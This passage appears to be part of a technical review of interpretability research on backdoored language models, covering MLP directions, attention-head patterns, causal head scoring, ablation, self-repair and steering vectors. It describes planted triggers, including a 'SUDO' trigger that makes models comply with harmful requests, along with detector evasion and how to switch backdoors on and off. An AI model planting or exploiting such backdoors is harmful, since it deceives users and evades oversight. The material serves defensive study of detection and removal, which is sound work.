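Lamparth and Reuel's results suggest that the backdoor consists of one or two directions that early MLPs amplify. There is good evidence for this in the toy models, where a rank-1 matrix replaced a whole MLP and its strength controlled the backdoor, while a comparable matrix in an attention layer did not control it.

The support is weaker for GPT-2 Medium. As the work on facts shows, a successful edit demonstrates that a change at one place can produce a behavior, but not that the trained model produces it there or in the same form. The strengthened replacement shows that rank-2 matrices at MLPs 2 and 3 can push the model towards toxic text after the trigger. It remains open whether the original MLPs did this in two dimensions or many more.

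Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention on a single direction can mislead. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 4 with the trigger and 0 without it, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both cases, although later layers would write toxic text if it were high. Copying the whole activation (4, 0) from a triggered run into an untriggered one changes nothing, since the second entry stays at 0. But suppose a researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The triggered activation contains about 2.83 units of it and the untriggered one none, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (2, 2). The second entry is now 2, so the model writes toxic text. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the backdoor, because the patch activated a path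 that the trigger never uses.

They found such dormant paths in real models, in the activations inside MLP layers, and showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-1 edit of the weights. This would explain why ROME can write a fact into a layer that doesn't store it. PCP ablation is less exposed to this problem because it picks directions by how much the outputs vary, without searching for ones that change the result. In the two-entry example it would choose the first entry, and scaling that would do nothing. But it searches for scaling factors that give the desired score, and large enough factors can push the residual stream to values it doesn't reach in ordinary use.

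One way to check this would be to fit the same replacement somewhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025) did this with attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* From the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, they chose the 16 whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a standard steering vector at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads mostly had no effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. The steering result was therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness resides in the chosen heads. They also trained edits at 24 randomly picked single heads. Five worked as well as fine-tuning, though none of the five had stood out at separating true from false answers.

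Lamparth and Reuel also searched for their scaling factors, though the search was much more limited than Wang and Veitch's training. In GPT-2 Medium, they report the fitted replacement only for MLPs 2 and 3. If rank-2 matrices at MLPs 13 and 14 could raise the score from 0.12 to 0.19 just as well, the result would be weak evidence about early layers. The closest check is the attention control in the toy model, and the larger model has no such control. The single-direction tests that began in 2025 come closer to answering the question.

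The emphasis on MLPs has held up in at least one newer model, though in a different part of the network. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of low-rank weight changes that users download and add to an existing model. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers) into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign. A trigger phrase made the poisoned adapter label malicious prompts as benign. Lelle ran the poisoned adapter on 30 malicious prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of weight matrix, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter.

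Without patching, 22 of the 30 prompts got through. Only one did when Lelle patched the matrix through which MLPs write to the residual stream in layers 18 to 21. Patching the matrix that determines what attention heads copy always left at least 14 getting through. Lelle concludes from this that attention is uninvolved, but a fall from 22 to 14 is about a third of the effect, and the experiment covered only one of the attention matrices. The layers that mattered most were about 14 to 25, in the middle and later part of the model, where Lamparth and Reuel had found nothing in GPT-2 Medium. The comparison uses only one poisoned and one clean adapter, and a filter that answers with a single word is very different from a model that continues a story.

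Lelle also tested the low-rank hypothesis on the weights of 34 adapters, 30 of them poisoned. If a backdoor took up few dimensions, the weight changes in poisoned adapters should concentrate in fewer directions than those in clean ones. Several measures of concentration separated the two groups barely better than chance, while the spread in size among an adapter's weight changes separated them perfectly. Lelle considers the hypothesis "decisively rejected", but one result in the same table points toward it. The entropy of the MLP changes, which is low when a few directions dominate, was lower in the poisoned adapter in about 92% of poisoned-clean pairs.

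## 2024 to mid-2025: Attention patterns in backdoored models

A model computes its attention weights on every run, so it is easy to observe which tokens the heads that carry a trigger's information attend to. Several studies looked in these weights for signs of a backdoor. They found differences between triggered and untriggered inputs, and between poisoned and clean models, but few tested whether those differences cause the planted behavior.

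### What an attention map shows

For every token position, a head computes a weight for each position that it can read:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ contain a query vector and a key vector for each position, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector. A high dot product between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ gives a high weight $A_{i,j}$. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to 1. The grid $A$ is the attention map. In a model that generates text from left to right, the map is triangular because no position can attend to a later one.

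The attention map doesn't show what the head adds to the residual stream. That also depends on each position's value vector, which contains the information the head copies. Suppose a head gives the trigger a weight of 0.9 and the word "film" a weight of 0.1. If the trigger's value vector is (0.1, 0) and the value vector of "film" is (5, 0), the output is 0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (5, 0) = (0.59, 0). The trigger gets 90% of the attention but contributes only 0.09 of the 0.59. Even a large contribution may not change the model's output, and testing whether it does requires an intervention such as ablation or patching.

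### Heads that read the trigger in BERT

The best-documented attention pattern comes from BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions and that developers often fine-tune to classify text. Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), brings together work that began in 2022. Its classifiers label reviews as positive or negative, and a trigger character, word or short phrase makes a poisoned classifier give the wrong label.

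One experiment measured how much attention each token receives, averaged over all positions that attend to it. The table compares clean and backdoored models, first over all heads and then over the 1% of heads with the highest concentration. A trigger of several tokens counts as one token.

| Tokens receiving attention | Clean, all heads | Backdoored, all heads | Clean, top 1% | Backdoored, top 1% |
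|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, no trigger in the text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens, trigger in the text | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

In backdoored models, the trigger receives about three times as much attention as the other tokens. Attention to the trigger varies widely between heads, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.172. The top heads direct 89% of their attention at the trigger, so most heads must be well below the mean. The top heads in clean models also give the trigger more attention than other tokens (0.210 against 0.077), so some concentration on an inserted word is normal.

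Lyu also counted how often inserting the trigger makes a head's focus drift to the trigger. A head counts as focused if more than a set share of the tokens (50% or 60% for movie reviews) give their largest attention weight to the same token. Lyu trained 900 classifiers on movie reviews, half of them poisoned, and sorted the focused heads by the kind of token they normally focus on. In 86% of the poisoned models and 1% of the clean ones, at least one head drifted from separators (punctuation and the markers at the start and end of a text). For heads that focus on strongly positive or negative words, the figures were 79% and 10%. Most drifting heads were in the last three of BERT's 12 layers.

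### Does the concentration cause the wrong label?

Lyu tested this by pruning the drifting heads in the poisoned models. The researchers set these heads' attention weights to zero and blocked the skip connection, which carries information past a head unchanged. Pruning all the drifting heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 31 percentage points for movie reviews and by 22 to 32 points across four datasets.

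Before pruning, the models mislabeled about 97% of triggered movie reviews (the attack success rate). Pruning the drifting heads raised accuracy on these reviews from roughly 3% to 34%, so the models still mislabeled about two thirds of them. The drifting heads carry part of the backdoor, but much of it survives without them. Some of the gain could also come from damage to the classifier, since random guessing between two labels would reach 50%. Pruning the same number of other heads would have helped separate the two explanations.

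Pruning the drifting separator heads added 22 points, while pruning the drifting heads that had focused on positive or negative words added only 2, even though the task is to judge sentiment. Lyu suggests that this is because separator heads are more numerous. But their number alone doesn't explain the gap, because a poisoned model had on average 13.9 drifting separator heads and 4.9 drifting sentiment heads, so pruning added about 1.6 points per separator head and 0.4 per sentiment head.

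Another experiment intervened during training. Lyu added a term to the training objective that rewards randomly chosen heads for reading the trigger in poisoned examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tal}} = -\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{i,t},$$

averaged over the poisoned examples, where $t$ is the trigger's position, $n$ the number of tokens and $H$ the number of chosen heads. The test case was a difficult attack, with only 1% of the training data poisoned and every poisoned example keeping its correct label. With a rare word as the trigger, the extra term raised the attack success rate in BERT from 22% to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed at about 90%. With a sentence structure as the trigger, the rate rose only from 36% to 44%.

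So concentrated attention can help a model learn a backdoor, at least when the trigger is a fixed string. Backdoors learned without the extra term may not depend on concentrated attention to the same degree.

The pattern is also hard to use for detection when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Lyu's detector inserts 5,486 neutral words into ordinary reviews, keeps those that flip the label, and checks whether attention heads shift their focus to them. It correctly classified 94% to 97% of models as clean or poisoned. On models attacked with the extra training term, its accuracy was only 50% to 67%, although their heads had been trained to do what the detector looks for. Lyu attributes this to the fixed word list, which contains no rare or complex triggers.

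### Attention while a model explains itself

Unlike BERT, a generative model can explain the label it gives. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, asked backdoored models to do this. For the attention analysis, they fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 clean and 50 poisoned movie reviews for 100 steps. The trigger was the word "random" at the end of a review, which made the model call a negative review positive. The model classified 97% of clean reviews correctly and gave at least 95% of triggered reviews the planted label.

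The researchers then had the model complete a sentence such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". On triggered reviews, its explanations were less coherent and varied more from one attempt to the next. About 17% of them named the trigger as the reason, for instance by calling "random" a fun word.

Ge and colleagues' measure, contextual reliance, compares attention to the input with attention to the tokens the model has already generated. For one head at one step,

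$$CR = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}},$$

where $\bar A_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight per input token and $\bar A_{\text{new}}$ the average weight per generated token. If 40 input tokens share a total weight of 0.8, their average is 0.02. If five generated tokens share the remaining 0.2, theirs is 0.04. Contextual reliance is then 0.02 / 0.06, or one third, although the input received 80% of the attention. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the review.

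For the overall comparison, the researchers averaged the weights over all heads in the last layer and over the generated tokens. Contextual reliance was lower on 100 triggered reviews than on 100 clean ones (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷), and attention to generated tokens was higher (p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁸). Such small p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how large the differences are or what caused them.

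The model may have looked back at the review less in the triggered runs because it had to defend a label that contradicts the review, while in the clean runs it usually defended a correct one. A model without a backdoor might do the same if it had to argue for a false label. Ge and colleagues tested an unpoisoned model, but they compared the quality of its explanations, not its attention. On a scale of 1 to 5, the trigger word lowered the explanations' overall quality score from 3.82 to 3.30 in the unpoisoned model and from 4.09 to 1.96 in the backdoored one.

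Their other internal measure, Mean Emergence Depth, estimates the model's prediction after each of the last ten layers, multiplies the top token's probability by the layer number, and averages the results. Despite its name, a higher score goes with an earlier or more confident answer. If the probability is 0.9 in all of layers 23 to 32, the score is 24.8, but if it is 0.9 only in the last five layers and zero before, the score is 13.5. Clean reviews scored higher than triggered ones (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰). This fits Ge and colleagues' conclusion that the answer appears later on triggered inputs, but the score can't distinguish a late answer from a less confident one.

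### Trigger length and the form of the pattern

A longer trigger gives attention heads more tokens to attend to. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that attention spreads out when the trigger is a sentence instead of a word, which would make a defense that removes heads with unusually focused attention less effective. They looked for similarity between heads instead. In backdoored versions of Llama 2, they compared pairs of heads by the cosine similarity of their attention from the generated tokens to the prompt, which is 1 when the two patterns have the same proportions.

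Jin and colleagues report the 99th percentile of similarity between attention heads, the value that only the most similar 1% of pairs exceed. For a word trigger, it was 0.915 on clean inputs and 0.992 on triggered ones. For a sentence-structure trigger, it rose from 0.885 to 0.972. The rise was about as large without a fixed trigger word, so this measure seems less tied to short triggers. Because similarity alone would also flag harmless heads, they combine it with a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance.

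Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, varied the trigger's length directly. They compared clean Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with versions poisoned by a single-token or a multi-token trigger. They used KL divergence, head ablation and activation patching. KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution $p$ is from a reference distribution $q$:

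$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

A row of attention weights is a probability distribution, so the formula can compare the same head's attention in two models. The divergence is 0 when the two rows are identical. If the head splits its attention (0.5, 0.5) between two tokens in the clean model and (0.9, 0.1) in the poisoned one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

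The deviations were mostly in later layers. The single-token trigger produced more localized changes, while the multi-token trigger produced changes spread more widely across heads. This is plausible, since a model has to combine the parts of a longer trigger before it can respond to the whole. The concentration in later layers resembles Lyu's result for BERT, but late deviations may reflect the model preparing to produce the planted output rather than recognizing the trigger.

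Microsoft researchers later used attention patterns in a scanner for backdoored models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) make a model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized, and use its outputs and attention heads to identify the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the attention pattern a "double triangle". According to AI News, the model processes the trigger almost independently of the surrounding text. Tokens that mostly attend to one another form a small triangle within the attention map, which would explain the name. Lyu and the Microsoft researchers both describe the trigger as hijacking attention, but the pattern in Lyu's classifiers is different, with the surrounding text attending heavily to the trigger.

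### The problem with comparing a clean and a poisoned model

Lasnier and colleagues object that Baker and Babu-Saheer's comparison does not separate the trigger's circuitry from other structural changes caused by poisoning. A model trained on poisoned data may learn to recognize the trigger, but it may also become more likely to produce the planted output in general or pick up the style of the new training examples. Some weights will also shift for reasons specific to one training run. Any of these changes could explain why a head differs between the two models.

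Patching between the models has the same problem. If copying a head's output from the clean model into the poisoned one stops the planted behavior, the head may carry the trigger's signal, or the poisoned model's other layers may have adapted to the head's new outputs and no longer work properly with the old ones. The same doubt applies to Lelle's patches from a clean adapter, which pointed to the MLP layers.

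Including untriggered inputs helps distinguish a response to the trigger from a general shift caused by poisoning. In Lyu's measurements, clean and backdoored models give tokens in untriggered text almost the same attention (0.039 and 0.040) and differ greatly only at the trigger. A general shift would have appeared in both kinds of input, so on this measure the concentration of attention looks like a response to the trigger.

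Later studies avoid comparing different models by testing one poisoned model and changing only the input. Jin and colleagues and Ge and colleagues compared inputs with and without the trigger, but some of the difference might arise because any unusual word changes attention. Lasnier and colleagues also ruled out that explanation by replacing the real trigger with matched fake ones. Since September 2025, researchers have also ranked attention heads by their measured effect on the planted behavior, rather than by which tokens they attend to.

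A one-model design can't show whether poisoning created a head's role or the head already had it, so a clean model is still the right reference for that question.

Even within one model, a reliable sign of the trigger may be of little use for removing the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied the French and German triggers in Gaperon with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features. Some features in the attention output separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from translation requests and ordinary text. But removing these features rarely stopped the model from switching languages, and activating them rarely made it switch. Features in the residual stream gave much better control, particularly for French.

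## September 2025: Scoring attention heads by their effect on the backdoor

An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but a head can attend strongly to the trigger and still contribute little to the planted output. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by their contribution. For every head in two chat models, they measured how much more probable the planted output becomes when only that head behaves as it does after the trigger. They presented the work as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the new title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

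According to both abstracts, removing about 3% of a model's heads lowers the attack success rate by over 90%. The results support this for two of the six backdoored models.

### Three backdoors in two chat models

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, for 16 passes over the data. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP weight matrices, so the backdoor could form in either kind of layer.

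| Backdoor | Trigger | Planted behavior | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label change | Lines of verse around a news article | The wrong topic label | The model gives the planted label |
| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024" before a harmless request | "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." | The answer contains this exact phrase |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request | Compliance with the request | The answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals |

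In the main text, the backdoor changes the label "World" to "Sports", but in the appendix, which also gives the scoring rule, it changes "Sports" to "World". The success rates for this backdoor are all multiples of 1/62, so they probably come from only 62 articles, in which case a single article shifts the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The rates for the other two backdoors come from 256 triggered prompts.

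Before scoring the attention heads, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream at the last token to distinguish triggered from untriggered inputs. The probes reached 90% to 100% accuracy on held-out inputs from layer 1 onwards. The trigger can therefore be detected in the activations from an early layer, but that doesn't show the model uses this information. A probe might do just as well on an unpoisoned model, since starting an input with "Current year: 2024" would change the activations of any model.

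### How a head gets its score

The method patches the average triggered output of one head into an untriggered run:

1. Run the poisoned model on triggered inputs (96 of them in the experiments) and record the output of each head at the last token position. The average for head $j$ in layer $i$ is $\bar a_{ij}$.
2. Run the model on an input $x$ without the trigger, but subtract the head's own output from the residual stream and add $\bar a_{ij}$ in its place. All other heads keep their normal behavior.
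3. Compare the probability of the planted output $y'$ with its probability in an unmodified run on the same input.

The difference is the causal indirect effect, or CIE:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{ij}) = P(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the planted output. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every extra token. The exponent turns this product into a geometric mean, a kind of average probability per token, which puts a one-word label and a ten-token refusal on the same scale.

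Suppose the planted output has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in the unmodified run. Their product is 0.008, and its cube root is 0.2. Replacing the head's output with its triggered average raises the probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The product is now 0.064 and its cube root is 0.4, so the head's CIE on this input is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The head's final score is its average CIE over many untriggered inputs (1,000 in the experiments).

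Measuring the probability of the planted output takes fewer runs than measuring the rise in attack success rate. The researchers already know the planted output, so they can append it to the prompt. In one run, the model then computes the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, in parallel. To find out whether an attack succeeds, the researchers would have to let the model write its answer one token at a time, so a ten-token refusal would take ten runs in sequence. The difference matters because scoring Llama-2's 1,024 heads on 1,000 inputs takes about a million runs even at one run per head and input.

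Yu and colleagues calculate a speedup of $|y'|$, the length of the planted output, assuming that the model reprocesses the whole text for every new token. In practice, models usually store their earlier results, so the saving in computation would be smaller. Measuring probability also detects small effects that don't change the success rate.

### Removing the top heads

Most heads score near zero, and only a few stand out. To check whether these few matter, the researchers set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered inputs. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, by the number of heads removed.

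| Model and backdoor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, label change | 100.0 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 42.58 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen, label change | 91.94 | 90.32 | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
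| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.05 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

Removing 32 heads cut the success rate, relative to its starting value, by 90% for Llama-2's label change and by 95% for its jailbreak. Only these two cases fit the abstract. The cut was 67% for Qwen's label change, about 31% for Qwen's jailbreak, 30% for Llama-2's refusal and 9% for Qwen's refusal. The average over the six models is 54%. The "3%" is also a little low for Qwen2.5-7B, where 32 of the 784 heads are about 4%.

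Yu and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper than in its abstract. They note that removing one to eight heads doesn't reliably lower the success rate and that large effects typically require removing at least 16. They conclude that the heads are relatively sparse but have to work together.

Llama-2's jailbreak weakens with every step, while removing eight heads barely affects its label change, which then drops sharply between eight and 16. Qwen's refusal becomes more frequent again between 16 and 32 heads. This rebound may be noise, since an independent reproduction, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, got 93.75% at 16 heads and 80.85% at 32.

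### High scores, small effects

The scores test sufficiency, while the ablations in the table test necessity. Their results differ most for Llama-2's fixed refusal. The 31st head in layer 30 raises the refusal's per-token probability by about 20%, but removing the top 16 heads, which almost certainly include this one, leaves the success rate at 98.44%, or 252 of 256 prompts.

Part of the explanation is that a score of 0.2 need not mean the model comes close to refusing. Suppose a planted output has four tokens, and an untriggered model gives the first a probability of 0.0001. Each of the other three follows naturally from the words before it, so the model gives each a probability of 1 once the preceding tokens are in place. The length-normalized probability is $0.0001^{1/4} = 0.1$. If a head raises the first token's probability to 0.0081, the result is $0.0081^{1/4} = 0.3$. The head's score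 is 0.2, as in the earlier example, but the model would still start the refusal less than once in a hundred attempts. Refusals are formulaic enough for something like this to happen, but the paper doesn't give the token-by-token probabilities needed to check.

The success rate has the opposite problem, because it can hide an ablation's effect. Yu and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step. If the trigger gives each token of the refusal a probability of 0.99 and removing eight heads lowers this to 0.70, the model still writes the same refusal, and the success rate stays at 100%. The rate falls only when another token becomes more probable. The sudden collapse of Llama-2's label change between eight and 16 heads could therefore reflect a steady loss of probability. Reporting the planted output's probability after each ablation would have shown whether the decline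 was gradual.

The scores also cover only what heads write at the last token position. A head that the backdoor needs can therefore score zero if it moves information about the trigger between earlier positions. It can also score zero if its contribution has no effect without another head's, as with the two heads in the introductory section that carry different words of the trigger.

The strong head is in layer 30 of 32, so it may only help turn a decision the model has already made into words. Antoun and colleagues describe this problem in Gaperon, using a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect. A late-layer feature can get a high estimate because it takes part in the model's final step towards French, even when changing the feature doesn't control the backdoor. In one analysis at layer 31 of the 8-billion-parameter model, three features were among the 20 with the highest estimates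 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The researchers cite this case to explain why they treat such estimates only as supporting evidence, alongside ablation and steering.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, describes the score differently. Its appendix defines the score as the drop in the planted output's probability on triggered inputs when the head's output is set to zero. That would be a necessity score and would match the ablation experiment much better, but it isn't the formula in the 2025 paper.

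### Self-repair after ablation

Even a well-chosen head may seem unimportant when researchers remove it, because other parts of the network compensate. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

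After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally push down the logit of the leading answer pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing an attention layer that adds 5 to a logit would lower the logit by about 1.5. McGrath and colleagues rejected the earlier guess that dropout causes this behavior, because their model was trained without dropout.

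Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single heads and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

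Self-repair in these experiments was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. In Llama-7B, a relative of Llama-2-7B-chat, the researchers ablated a head in layer 30 on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. In more than 40% of these cases, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the lost effect.

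Neither study involved backdoors, but the mechanism could explain why Llama-2's refusal persists after 16 heads are removed. The scoring method would also tend to miss the backup heads. A head that becomes active only when another head fails does little on an ordinary triggered input. Its average triggered output is close to its normal output, so inserting that average into an untriggered run has almost no effect, and the head gets a low score. It therefore isn't among the top 32 and can take over when the researchers remove those heads. They could have looked for such heads by rescoring the remaining heads after each removal, but they took all 32 from a single ranking of the intact model.

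Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Setting a head's output to zero usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes everything that remains larger. Rushing and Nanda found this effect for one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, on 100% of the tokens they examined with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. On average, the rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, and they advise against zero ablation partly for this reason.

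But the rescaling can't explain the surviving refusals. It multiplies all logits by the same number, which doesn't change the most probable token, and the models in Yu and colleagues' experiments always chose that token. The other responses, from attention heads and MLP neurons, are better candidates.

### Choosing the heads together

If ranking heads individually misses important ones because they have backups or work together, choosing a whole group at once should do better. *SafeSeek* learns which group to remove by giving each head an adjustable number and rounding it to 0 (remove the head) or 1 (keep it). Training starts with all heads in place and adjusts the numbers so that the model answers both triggered and untriggered inputs as it normally would, while a penalty discourages removing heads. Rounding blocks the gradients that training needs, so the method uses the straight-through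 estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing them.

The researchers trained the numbers on 100 examples from a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused requests that began with the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". Removing the selected 3.61% of heads, about 37 of 1,024, lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 6.6%. On prompts from a different dataset, the rate after removal was 14.4%. Reworded refusals can't account for most of this drop, because the word overlap between the model's responses to triggered prompts and the reference answers also rose, from a score of 2.9 to 63.4 (the score was 50.1 before poisoning). Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 72.5% before the removal and 72.9% after.

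Switching off 32 heads from the 2025 ranking left Llama-2's refusal rate at 69.53%, so the ranking may have missed the heads that matter. The comparison is loose because the model and the trigger are both different. There are also a huge number of ways to choose 37 heads from 1,024, and a search that rewards the disappearance of the refusal may find heads whose removal blocks the backdoor even though it doesn't normally work through them. Wang and Veitch's trained edits of truthfulness worked about as well at random heads as at chosen ones, which is a reason for caution, although those edits could do much more than switch heads off. The heads-only experiment also didn't test whether the selected heads could produce the refusal without the others.

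Removing 0.59% of individual neurons (the output units of the MLP weight matrices) along with 1.37% of heads lowered the success rate further, to 0.8%, but the mathematics score dropped to 65.1%. The backdoor therefore seems to use neurons as well as heads, which is unsurprising because the fine-tuning also changes the MLP weights.

Ablating a single head can have a larger effect when the ablation is done differently. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), by some of the same researchers, made one head at a time attend equally to all tokens, so that it still passed on information but no longer selected which tokens to draw it from. For individual heads in the layers most critical to the backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In the September 2025 table, removing the top-ranked head lowers the rate by at most 15 points and usually by less than 2. The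 larger drops don't necessarily mean that the head carries more of the backdoor, because a head with equal attention still writes to the residual stream, and its unfamiliar output may disrupt later layers more than removing the head would.

### The missing random-head control

Removing any 32 heads can damage a model, but Yu and colleagues don't report a control that removes 32 random heads, in either the main text or the appendices. Their only random baseline is for the backdoor vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of the top 32 heads. They also didn't measure how well the models handle ordinary tasks after the ablations.

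Other head studies have included such checks. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, researchers looked for heads that retrieve information from a long text. They ablated 50 selected heads in Qwen3-8B and ran a control with random heads. They also tested the model on factual recall and arithmetic, and neither got worse.

A failed variant of *SafeSeek* shows that damage to a model can be mistaken for removal of its backdoor. When the researchers left out the straight-through estimator, ablating neurons also brought the attack success rate to 0%, but the model stopped refusing because the ablation had broken it. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 0% too, and it scored 25.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

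If removing attention heads left a model writing nonsense, the model would give neither the planted label nor the exact refusal, so both of those success rates in the 2025 study would fall. But nonsense would count as a successful jailbreak, because it contains no refusal phrase. Nonsense output can't explain why Llama-2's jailbreak rate fell to 3.52%, since 247 of its 256 answers must have contained a refusal phrase. This makes the jailbreak result the strongest in the table. The remaining alternative explanation is that removing the heads made Llama-2 more inclined to refuse any request. Running the same ablation on harmless requests would have revealed this.

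## September 2025 to 2026: A vector built from backdoor heads, and what subtracting it restores

Setting high-scoring heads to zero weakened some of the backdoors in Llama-2 and Qwen but barely affected others. Yu and colleagues also added up the outputs of the 32 top-scoring heads on triggered inputs, called the sum the backdoor vector, and tested whether it could turn the backdoors on and off. According to their abstract, a single intervention on one activation can raise the attack success rate to about 100% on inputs without the trigger, or lower it to about 0% on inputs with it.

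An independent researcher later repeated part of this work with the published code and got similar success rates. The researcher then read the models' outputs and found that they had very often replaced the planted refusal with another refusal.

### From 32 heads to one vector

The backdoor vector is

$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{ij},$$

where $\bar a_{ij}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $i$ at the last token of triggered inputs, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of the 32 heads with the highest scores. All heads write to the same residual stream, so their outputs can be summed even when the heads are in different layers.

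The researchers then changed the residual stream at the last token, after one chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + V_b \quad\text{(untriggered input)}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - V_b \quad\text{(triggered input)}.$$

The remaining layers process the shifted vector as usual. This is steering with the strength fixed at 1 or −1, so the researchers only had to choose a layer.

The backdoor vector contains more than the trigger's effect on the heads. Suppose a head writes (2, 3) on an average untriggered input and (2, 5) on an average triggered one. The trigger changes the head's output by (0, 2), the difference in means, but the vector includes the whole (2, 5). Adding (2, 5) to an untriggered run, where the head has already written (2, 3), gives (4, 8), which doubles the first entry even though the trigger doesn't affect it. Subtracting (2, 5) from a triggered run gives (0, 0), the same as setting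 the head to zero. To undo the trigger's effect, the subtraction would have to return the head's contribution to (2, 3).

In an ordinary run, the highest-scoring head for Llama-2's fixed refusal contributes at layer 30. When the researchers insert the vector after layer 5, that head's contribution also arrives 25 layers early, so it can affect all the layers in between.

### What adding and subtracting did

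The table gives the attack success rate in percent, scored as in the ablation experiment. The "random" columns give the average result for ten vectors, each built in the same way from 32 randomly chosen heads.

| Model and backdoor | No trigger | Vector added | Random added | With trigger | Vector subtracted | Random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, label change | 0.00 | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100.0 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
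| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 0.00 | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100.0 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
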